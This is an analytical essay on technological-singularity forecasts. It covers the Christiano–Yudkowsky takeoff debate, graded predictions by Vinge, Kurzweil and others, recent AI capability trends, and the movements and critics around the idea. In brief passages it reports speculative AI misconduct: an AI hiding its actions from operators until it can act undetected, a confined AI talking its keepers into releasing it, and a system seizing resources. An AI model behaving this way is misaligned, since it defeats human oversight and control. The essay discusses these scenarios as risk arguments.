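Suppose annual growth over five years is 10%, 15%, 25%, 35% and then 100%. Output multiplies by 2.13 in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If growth is instead 5%, 8%, 15%, 30% and then 100%, output rises by only 70% before the final year, and the takeoff is fast. Either economy would be unlike any before it. World growth had reached about 5.5% a year in 2006–2007, and doubling output in four years requires growth more than three times as fast. Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff could easily count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

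Christiano mainly argues that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. If investors would pay a certain sum for an AI that could take over the world, others would have paid half as much six months earlier for one that only earned enormous profits, so no laboratory would be without competitors.

Christiano also expected AI to take over research gradually. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research a year and AI contributes 1 unit, which doubles every year. The total rises from 101 to only 116 in four years, but reaches 228 after seven. AI overtakes people in the seventh year, though its contribution still only doubles once a year. He saw no reason why AI should contribute almost nothing until it can double its own ability in seconds.

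This argument is about the path to an intelligence explosion, which Christiano considers very likely. Like Kurzweil, he extends trends, looks for the date when machines match people, and expects the contributions of many groups to add up to a smooth curve. He takes the feedback loop from Good. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he describes AI that makes research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, this would be Yudkowsky's 1996 sum with a shorter first step, so "slow" describes only how the process begins.

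### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky commented on the essay live in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano for about two hours. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Christiano had written that believers in a fast takeoff expect growth to leap from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected this description. He expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no measurable period of 3,000% growth (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

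Yudkowsky expected world output to follow its existing trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore regulation altogether. Developers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. Better AI would speed up the design but not the approval. He thought regulation also limits output in housing and medicine more than a lack of cleverness does. Christiano doubted that every country would block the growth of factories, solar panels, robots and mines.

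Yudkowsky also argued that an almost finished technology can have far less than its full effect. The first nuclear pile was nearly critical an hour before it reached criticality, but it was still of no use to anyone. He knew of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He added that a small gain in an AI's ability could completely change how it chooses to act. A system that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would still do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it might act at once if it could hide everything.

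Christiano replied that such leaps happen where few people are trying. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go because a large, well-funded team entered a field where progress had come from individual programmers. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI before the decisive systems arrived, which would leave no easy leaps. Yudkowsky thought this assumed a world without secrets. Those trillions might go into something close to the right method, while one group spends a billion dollars on the right one before anybody else has spent a tenth of that on it.

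Yudkowsky's objection is strong, because heavy investment in a field doesn't guarantee heavy investment in every promising idea. But Christiano also had a fair complaint, which he put as "you don't get to win until doom". He had named things he expected to see along the way, such as steadily more useful coding assistants, and he asked Yudkowsky to do the same. Yudkowsky found it hard to name any sign of his scenario that would appear long before the end.

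Another limitation of the test is that it measures only how fast total output grows, so a four-year doubling would pass whether one firm produced it or a million. Christiano imagined Google and its peers rising from about 1% of the American economy each to something like 10–20%. Growth that is slow by his definition could still leave a handful of companies in control of most of the world's AI.

### How close are the leaders?

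In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a near-term question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had done it. Because Yudkowsky had thought the outcome at least twice as likely, someone who had trusted both men equally should then have put about 67% on Yudkowsky's view.

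That is a small shift, and the details weaken it further. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The result also fits Christiano's picture of close competition in one respect, since models from two rival companies solved the same five problems at the same contest.

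Insights about AI have leaked quickly so far, as Hanson expected. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Google and Anthropic have each since had models that topped major tests. Models that anyone can download have lagged somewhat behind the leading ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model of that kind.

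Chips are the main exception. In 2021 Christiano predicted that competition would erode Nvidia's large markup on its processors, and Yudkowsky remarked that such a markup already fit poorly with Christiano's view of competition. Nvidia still dominates the market in 2026. One company can evidently keep a large lead for years despite heavy investment and many rivals, at least when the product is hard to manufacture.

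The close race between AI developers today is evidence of what happens while people still direct the research. Knowledge spreads because researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and competitors can study every released model. A laboratory whose AI systems did most of the research could keep its best model for internal use, and its new ideas would no longer spread through departing employees. Its rivals might be no more months behind than they are today, but the gap in capability would be larger because each month would contain many more doublings.

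On the other hand, the leader would need computing power to use its ideas, and its rivals own much of it. The answer may also change as the explosion proceeds. One company could run the software loop in its own data centres, but it couldn't run the chip production loop without factories, mines and suppliers in many countries. An explosion that began in one laboratory would then have to spread through the economy to continue, unless the first system had become powerful enough to take what it needed.

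## When was the singularity supposed to come, and how have the dates held up?

The best-known dates for the singularity refer to different events. Vinge gave a date for the first superhuman mind. Kurzweil gave one date for human-level AI and another for a merger of people with machines. Yudkowsky's date was for the point at which self-improvement takes off, and Vassar's was for the end of people's chance to steer history.

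The wording comes partly from the four men's own texts and partly from other people's records. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil, quotes recent versions of his two dates. Boys Who Cried AI, an amateur archive of failed AI predictions, gives a guess Yudkowsky made in 2001. In *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, a report for Harper's Magazine, Frank (2015) records what Vassar told him in California in summer 2013.

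| Who and when | Wording | Event | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | "during the next thirty years" | Creation of greater-than-human intelligence | Missed in 2023 |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | The same | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | "capable of passing the Turing test", by 2029 | Strong AI | Open |
| Kurzweil, later | "do everything that any human being can do", by 2029 | AI that matches people at every task | Open |
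| Kurzweil, later | "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold", by 2045 | The singularity, as a merger with machines | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" | A self-improving AI "going critical" | Missed |
| Vassar, about 2011, in Hertling's notes | "now through 2030 is the entire window of opportunity we have to affect history" | End of human influence over the future | Open |
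| Vassar, 2013 | "fairly total cultural transition", "between 2020 and 2035 or so" | A younger generation takes over the institutions | Open |

### Vinge's window

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware and on estimates of how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is almost the same. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

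Vinge presented the essay at the end of March 1993, so his thirty-year deadline passed about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. By METR's measurements, GPT-4 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. It was far from superhuman, so the thirty-year prediction was wrong. An abstract published with the NASA version gives a date for an easier event, having the technological means to create a superhuman mind. That claim is harder to judge, because a superhuman system built in 2029 might need only technology that people already had in 2023.

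Vinge's wider window closes at the end of 2030. His prediction will have failed if no computer, network or enhanced person has surpassed the human mind by then, but his criteria were broad. He counted people working closely with computers as one route to superhumanity, and thought that a PhD with a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". By that standard, the event had already happened in 1993. A fairer test is whether progress has become much faster, as he predicted it would once greater-than-human minds drove it.

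He also listed signs to expect along the way. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, technological unemployment would finally become real, and even radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. He gave no quantities or dates for these signs, so they are little help in judging his forecast.

### Kurzweil's two versions of 2029

Kurzweil bases his dates on the falling price of computing, but he has described the 2029 event in two ways. In 2002 he described it as a program passing the Turing test. A program could do that and still not meet his later description, because it couldn't fix a roof or nurse a patient. His bet with Kapor is the easiest of his claims to settle, since it concerns a single test.

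The 2045 date is harder to judge because nobody has a unit for "effective intelligence". Kurzweil would clearly be wrong if, by then, hardly anyone had a device that adds thinking capacity to the brain. If many people had one, he and his critics could still disagree about whether effective intelligence had increased a billionfold.

### Yudkowsky's dates, and why he stopped giving them

In 1996, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to date the singularity to 2021. That year passed without one, and his 2001 guess was also wrong. In the same period, he wrote that he had a "target date" rather than a projection. He wanted the singularity to happen in 2005 and thought he had a reasonable chance if someone gave him $100 million a year.

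In their classification of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala would call this a plan, a claim that a project will succeed if somebody carries it out. The passing of 2005 doesn't strictly refute the plan, because nobody paid for it. Frank reports that the Singularity Institute's annual revenue first passed $1 million in 2012. But a forecast that depends on such funding is of little use for predicting when the event will happen.

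Yudkowsky later disowned everything he had written up to 2001. He now considers it harmful to name particular years, though he concedes that his behaviour implies he expects a date well before 2050. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacks forecasts that estimate the brain's computing power and then look up when computers will match it. An artificial mind may work quite differently from a brain, so the brain's computing power doesn't show how much the machine will require.

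The essay opens with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec, in 1988, predicts strong AI for about 2010. Christiano objected in a comment that this misreads Moravec, who had forecast only that people could buy enough computing power for a humanlike machine for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030. Another reader pointed to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's 1988 book, which gives 2028. Whether Moravec was wrong therefore depends on which event readers think he was predicting. The 2010 date for strong AI has been missed, but the 2028 date for human equivalence and the 2030 date for $1,000 computing power are still open.

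Christiano also used chess to examine how far hardware can predict ability. A modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to less than a thousandth. Better hardware therefore helped much more than better software. But the old program could not have reached the standard of 2015 with any amount of computing. Hardware trends can therefore predict the date of an achievement only if the method is already known and just needs more computing power.

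### Vassar's two dates

Vassar took 2030 from Vinge. He based the later date on a generational transfer of power, though people sometimes quote it as if it were about AI. He gave it while driving Frank back to a hotel after a party at a workshop on rational thinking. He argued that a disempowered younger generation would inherit power anyway, because everyone older would sooner or later be "too old and too technologically obsolete and too bankrupt". In his view, the old institutions might break down or change hands, but they couldn't stay as they were.

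Generations always replace one another, so the claim depends on the words "fairly total", which Vassar didn't say how to measure. A world in 2035 with much the same governments, universities and companies as in 2020 would count against him. A month earlier he had told Frank about several "countdowns" on different time scales, including environmental destruction, nuclear war and an AI that its makers can't control. Only the last has much to do with the singularity.

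The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who read one another and use the same hardware charts tend to arrive at similar years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found in a 2016 review that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts it collected came from three groups, including the first generation of AI scientists and a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions, including one by Kurzweil, and judged expert predictions of AI dates to be generally unreliable.

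### How often has Kurzweil been right?

Of the four, only Kurzweil made enough definite predictions to score. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His well-known accuracy figure of 86% combines the first two groups.

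Other people graded the predictions less generously. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers answered him directly, and a second group worked through a volunteering website. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results of a later exercise, in which 34 volunteers used the same scale to grade 105 statements about 2019. The harshest grader was Luu (2022), who in *futurist predictions* checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited as proof of the 86% figure.

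| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, several target years | 7% | not given |

In the three volunteer rows, "right" includes "weakly true" and "wrong" includes "weakly false". The volunteers marked the remaining tenth or so as impossible to decide.

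The gap between 86% and 42% comes largely from how the graders read the predictions. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and he considered it enough that such displays existed. He allowed himself a few extra years too, arguing that the book gave decades rather than exact years. IEEE Spectrum makes the same complaint about his 2005 claim that "By 2010 computers will disappear", which he could defend because tiny processors had spread into everyday objects.

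The way a grader splits the text also changes the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer graded these as two predictions, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for the one about local roads. Many of his predictions also depend on one another. If someone predicts faster chips in laptops, phones and supercomputers, a single fact about chips can make all three predictions right or wrong.

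These problems affect the independent scores too, and Luu's 7% isn't comparable with the others because he scored a different list of predictions. He gave Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil wasn't unusually bad for a futurist by this standard. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50%, but on only nine predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years in a field he knew well. Even 30% could be respectable for specific claims ten years ahead. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", which seems fair.

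A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were more accurate for software than for hardware and biology. Speech recognition and machine translation arrived, though some of it came late, but carbon nanotube chips did not. All the volunteers rejected his predictions for 2019 of fully convincing virtual touch and of three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls.

Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing have done worst. Luu notes that in 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. He thought the gain was already almost half a year per year, but it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by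 2024.

This pattern gives some reason to take Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI more seriously than his 2045 date for the merger. Human-level AI is mainly a software problem, while the merger needs nanobots in the brain, which involve both tiny hardware and medicine.

### Does Vinge's record support his claim about 2030?

According to Hertling's notes, Vassar reasoned that Vinge's method of extending trends had worked before but produced no predictions past 2030, so there was a "pretty good chance" that Vinge was right about the singularity too.

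Vinge's record still needs checking, because nobody has graded his predictions the way volunteers graded Kurzweil's. Hertling's notes name only computer-generated imagery and give no count of failures. Luu found that famous futurists often make hundreds of predictions and then mention only the successes, though Vinge may well be an exception.

Even a perfect record would help less than Vassar supposes, because it would be just as likely if no break were coming. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief in a real break near 2030. If the break is real, Vinge's method is certain to fail there. If it isn't, assume the method still has a 50% chance of failing at about that range, as forecasting methods often do. Learning that it fails there raises the belief from 10% to 18%. For the belief to reach 70%, the method's chance of failing without a real break would have to be less than 5%.

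The grades given to Kurzweil's predictions suggest that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look, even without a singularity. Volunteers marked 42% of his ten-year predictions as right, but only 24% of his twenty-year predictions from the same book. The comparison is rough because the predictions and most of the graders were different.

Vinge gave the same window in 2010 as in 1993, which favours Vassar. If Vinge's method simply had a limited range, the limit should have moved from about 2030 to the late 2040s over those years. The unchanged window would be good evidence if Vinge had worked it out afresh each time, but he may only have repeated it.

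A more basic problem is that the method did not produce the 2030 limit. Vinge expected hardware to make superhuman minds possible by then, and he stopped forecasting there because he expected those minds to appear. In his 2007 talk, he assumed that they would not appear and described thousands of years of later history. Vassar's argument therefore uses Vinge's prediction as evidence for that same prediction. The inference about the window for influencing history also has a gap, because people who build the first superhuman minds could still influence what follows, as Vinge's comparison with an avalanche implies.

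### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they date different events. The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users about two kinds of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

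| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,800 users | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,900 users | One system passes a long, adversarial Turing test, answers questions in many fields, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
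| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The last two dates assume that the event happens before 2100, and the experts gave that a median chance of 80%. Together, their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

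Kurzweil's 2029 date looks about right or very early, depending on which of his definitions is used. His Turing test is close to the easier Metaculus question, where the median forecast is a year before his date. But his other definition, an AI that can do everything a person can do, includes physical work. That makes it more demanding than the institute's definition, and the institute's experts expect even theirs to be met only around 2050.

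The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, starts by asking when an AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company, a narrower event than the singularity. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

Their forecast is very sensitive to that number. METR put the best model's task length at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16. At 4 to 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach it in the second half of 2028. At seven months, the rate METR had found for 2019 to 2025, it would take until spring 2030. These are not dates for a superhuman mind in Vinge's sense, since a system might complete a year-long software project without surpassing people at anything else.

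### Has progress followed a smooth curve?

METR's measure and Epoch AI's capability index are the best available tests of whether AI ability, rather than the price of computing, improves regularly. METR's figures are again for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

| Model | Date | METR task length | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142 |
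| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The time horizons METR measured grew faster than its older trend implied. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7's one-hour horizon would have grown to 3.3 hours a year later and 12 hours in March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, thirteen months early. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates by others put the doubling time closer to four months.

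Epoch's index shows a similar change of pace. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra it rose about 16 points a year, so the faster pace has stayed fairly steady. The speedup came around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

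Progress has been regular enough for forecasts a year or so ahead, but the rate changed once, in 2024, in a way that could not be seen in the earlier data. Kurzweil's theory allows for a shorter doubling time, and he expected new methods to replace old ones. But his formula describes how much computing $1,000 buys, and AI companies also spent far more each year, so a forecaster with perfect figures for the price of computing would still have missed the change.

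The data don't show Yudkowsky's explosion either. A runaway loop should keep raising the rate of progress, but Epoch's index has risen at a steady rate. METR's tasks are too short to show whether the doubling time has fallen since spring 2026, when AI systems began to do more of the research, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### If one of the dates comes true

If a laboratory built an AI in 2029 that could do everything a person can, Kurzweil would have named the right year. If the AI soon surpassed people, that would fall inside Vinge's window, and Yudkowsky could say that the conditions for an intelligence explosion now existed. All three visions are consistent with such an AI, so building it wouldn't show which of them is right.

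If the 2029 prediction comes true, Kurzweil will deserve some credit for committing to the date decades in advance. But others came close by similar reasoning, including Moravec, whose book gave 2028, so the success would mainly support the use of hardware trends. Kurzweil also expected the software to come mostly from models of the brain, and developers took another route. Luu says futurists' scores would fall further if he marked a prediction wrong whenever its predicted cause was wrong.

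If Kurzweil's date of 2029 proved accurate, the following years would test the rest of his forecast. It would hold if computing prices and technology kept to their old pace until the 2040s while people gradually merged with machines. If AI systems instead multiplied the speed of research within months, his curve would fail even though his date was right. Vinge's claim would depend on whether people could still foresee what the new minds did.

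A missed date would also count differently against each of them. Yudkowsky's failed dates don't undermine his feedback argument, because he took them from hardware trends, which the argument doesn't need. Vinge would have to admit surprise if no superhuman mind had arrived by 2031, but his claim that people can't foresee what follows one could still hold if it arrived in 2060. A missed date would damage Kurzweil's thesis most, because he argues that technology follows curves regular enough to predict dates from.

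## What did each vision lead its followers to build and to argue for?

The three visions lead to different responses to the prospect of a singularity. Vinge thought competition would make it hard to prevent and favoured strengthening human minds. Kurzweil treated it as inevitable and largely good. Yudkowsky first tried to hasten superintelligence, then to make it safe, and now campaigns to stop its development.

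### Amplify, wait or intervene

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace how Vinge's reasons for expecting the singularity changed. In 1983 he was already sure it would come, although he thought nobody could predict the technical route and that the route didn't matter. In 1993 he also argued that superhuman machines would bring such an advantage that somebody would build them whatever the risk. He thought a country that banned them would only ensure that someone else got them first.

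Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have time to devise helpful-sounding advice that would set it free. He therefore preferred routes to superhumanity that start from people, which he called intelligence amplification. His proposals were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He expected amplification to be easier than building a mind from nothing, but he didn't think it was safe, because humans have a long history of deadly competition.

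Chess also shows a weakness in the plan. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but today's programs are so good that a human partner adds little. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, amplification would only postpone the point when machines outperform people.

Kurzweil's vision gives his followers less to do. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity our "destiny", and he extends his law from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a future in which intelligence fills the universe. Someone who believes this would sensibly try to understand what is coming and live to see it. In 2004 Kurzweil co-wrote a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

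Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. He assumed that a superintelligence would be benevolent. Within eight months he had begun to doubt this, and he turned to what he called friendly AI, the problem of building a mind that would care about human interests. In January 2024 his institute announced that it was shifting its priorities to policy and public communication. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understood such systems much better. He and Soares made the same case to general readers in a 2025 book.

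These programmes contradict one another, but they all assume the same feedback loop. They differ because Yudkowsky changed his view of a superintelligent mind's values. If such a mind would be kind, every year of delay means deaths that it could have prevented. If its values depend on its makers, they have to get those values right before its intelligence starts to grow rapidly. And if nobody knows how to do that, they shouldn't build it.

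### A man with an idea

Yudkowsky's June 2002 post on Kurzweil was mostly about this difference in attitude. Goertzel had suggested that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky replied that Kurzweil was "a man with an idea", while "We are people with a cause". By his account, Kurzweil reacted with blank incomprehension whenever anyone suggested influencing the singularity, and thought he had won once the audience believed it would happen.

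Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster who wants to defend a good future as inevitable has a motive to reject every research project proposed to make it more likely. If a project would raise the chance of a good outcome, then that outcome isn't certain without it, so accepting the proposal means giving up the claim of inevitability.

That is a fair objection to any promise of a good outcome, but Yudkowsky was less fair to Kurzweil. He claimed in the post that Kurzweil would never admit any route to AI except copying the brain, because that route was the easiest to defend on television. In his dialogue with More the same year, Kurzweil called copying the brain one workable path among others.

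Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if Kurzweil used his next book to call on students to enter relevant professions, or gave some money to brain modelling. Kurzweil came close to the first in 2009, when Singularity University, which he had helped to found, opened at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its main purpose, though, was to prepare future leaders for accelerating change, not to make AI safe.

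### Allies who shared a word

Despite all this, Yudkowsky thought in 2002 that Kurzweil probably did more good than harm. People who liked Kurzweil's version might search the web for "Singularity" and find the Singularity Institute.

The two men soon became allies. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a magazine report on the movement, describes how Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute and then a board member. Its reporter thinks both sides gained, because Kurzweil needed a link to the activists if he was to lead a movement, and the institute needed his reputation and contacts. One of those contacts was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, who helped make the institute financially secure.

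In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The institute held it every year until 2012, and more than 900 people came in 2009. Speakers didn't have to agree on what a singularity was. Bostrom and More spoke at the first Summit, but so did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had argued against re-engineering human beings. Vinge spoke in 2008 and 2012.

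A blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, watched Vassar moderate a panel at the 2009 Summit. Thiel said that after he learned about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he realised there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to do so. Both remarks were vague enough for an admirer of Kurzweil to applaud, although Yudkowsky wanted to save the world from the kind of AI that someone might build by default.

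The Summits also brought together people who later built AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its early investors. Chris Olah spoke in 2012 and later co-founded Anthropic.

Some members of the three schools disliked sharing the word "singularity". When Kurzweil's university was announced, Anissimov complained that the schools were competing for it. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports his point that each school interpreted the word differently, and adds that it had therefore lost any useful meaning. Critics also found Kurzweil the easiest to attack, and then blamed the others for his predicted dates and promises.

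In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web address and the Summit to Singularity University. The next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky later told Scientific American that he dropped the word "singularity" because it was "a suitcase word with too many mutually incompatible meanings".

### Horgan's mistake

The interviewer was the science journalist John Horgan. In 2008 he had spoken at the Summit and also attacked the singularity in IEEE Spectrum as a religious rather than a scientific vision. He had also interviewed Yudkowsky that year for the video site Bloggingheads.tv, and he admits that it went badly because he assumed Yudkowsky "was a disciple" of Kurzweil.

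When Horgan later asked Yudkowsky how his views differed from Kurzweil's, he listed eleven differences. He doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from merging people with machines. He said it took a century after the first cars before anyone could even begin to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and a car would still be faster. He expected AI to draw as little on neuroscience as the first aeroplanes drew on the anatomy of birds. He also rejected the claim that the world is on course for wonderful times, because he thought good outcomes would take hard work that the people in charge may have little reason to do.

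Because the visions differ, an objection to one may not apply to another. Evidence that brain science is still primitive weakens the case for the route to AI that Kurzweil described in 2005, but it doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument. A critic who treats the two men as one school may wrongly think it refutes both.

### Is it a religion?

In his essay on the three schools, Yudkowsky (2007) listed the charge of "geek religion" as a "dreaded fourth meaning" of "singularity", which he named Apocalyptism. Serious critics also make this charge, and Kurzweil has sometimes invited it, as when he was asked in a documentary about his life whether God exists and answered "Not yet".

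In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay in The Economist, the political scientist Farrell traces two rival sects back to Vinge's 1993 essay. One worships progress, and its manifesto, by the investor Marc Andreessen, uses "we believe" 113 times. The other fears godlike machines, and its members discussed Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it was possible and didn't help to create it. Farrell compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists.

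Farrell's main complaint is about which AI issues get attention. At the British government's 2023 AI summit, the main event was about threats to human survival and AI's ability to transform the world. People who wanted to discuss communities or power had to do so at side events.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, had friends in the movement and also found its central idea basically religious. He granted that computers help to design better computers, but he had several doubts about the rest:

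- Growth curves that look exponential turn into S-curves when they meet physical limits.
- Stock markets and the weather are already unpredictable, so an unpredictable future is nothing new.
- A modern economy rewards specialists, so specialised programs would beat any general intelligence in the market.
- Learning programs need an accurate simulation of whatever they are learning about, and good simulations exist for very few things.

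The physical limits are real, but they may be too far away to restrict the next century much. The comparison with markets and weather is also weaker than it looks, because people can forecast both in general terms, such as the range of temperatures next July. Vinge claimed that even such general forecasts might fail. Szabo's prediction about specialists has held up badly, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that write programs, prove theorems and answer questions about law. His point about simulations has held up better, since AI still improves fastest where a computer can check the answer.

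Yudkowsky gave Horgan a more general reply to the charge of escapism: "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether a self-improving AI took off or fizzled out depended on facts about algorithms, and that some people would be escapist in either case.

Yudkowsky is right that motives can't settle the question, but in 2002 he himself explained Kurzweil's views by what Kurzweil wanted to believe and could defend on television. Motives are also a good reason to check a claim more carefully. Farrell's complaint about attention doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, though its force depends on how large the danger is. Yudkowsky conceded to Horgan that if there is no intelligence explosion, or if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, all his institute's work was unnecessary.

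Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers critics who lump singularity believers with several related movements under that acronym. It argues that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that a community that tries to do so isn't sinister. This is a good defence of the community, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Kurzweil, who predicts a date after which death becomes optional.

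### Who is "we"?

Other critics thought the movement ignored politics. The futurist Jamais Cascio spoke at the 2007 Summit and expected machine intelligence to arrive soon. But he told Maisonneuve that many supporters of the singularity disliked the messiness of human relations and left it out of their story. "Software is political," he said, so a general AI would have politics too. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist who had grown up around Marxism, resented this criticism. He knew that technology involves money and power, and he was tired of critics who took him for a naive science-fiction fan.

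Maisonneuve's reporter described to Vassar some political scenarios in which people and machines formed destructive alliances. Vassar dismissed them all as anthropomorphic, because they treated AI as if it were human. The reporter replied that a plan to give AI "our values" does the same, and asked whose values the designers would choose. That is a fair question for the friendly AI programme, because even with a perfect method for giving a machine values, somebody would have to choose them.

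In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker extends the criticism to much of Silicon Valley, including Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, Yudkowsky's fear of extinction and billionaires' plans for space colonies. He finds no good evidence that these futures will arrive. He argues that they promise an escape from death and physical limits, justify their promoters' power, and draw effort away from problems such as climate change. His argument about power could hold even if he is wrong about AI. His scientific doubts need a separate answer for each vision, because the evidence for nanobots in the bloodstream is very different from the evidence for AI systems that do AI research.

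### Does believing in it bring it about?

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that the idea of a technological singularity is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

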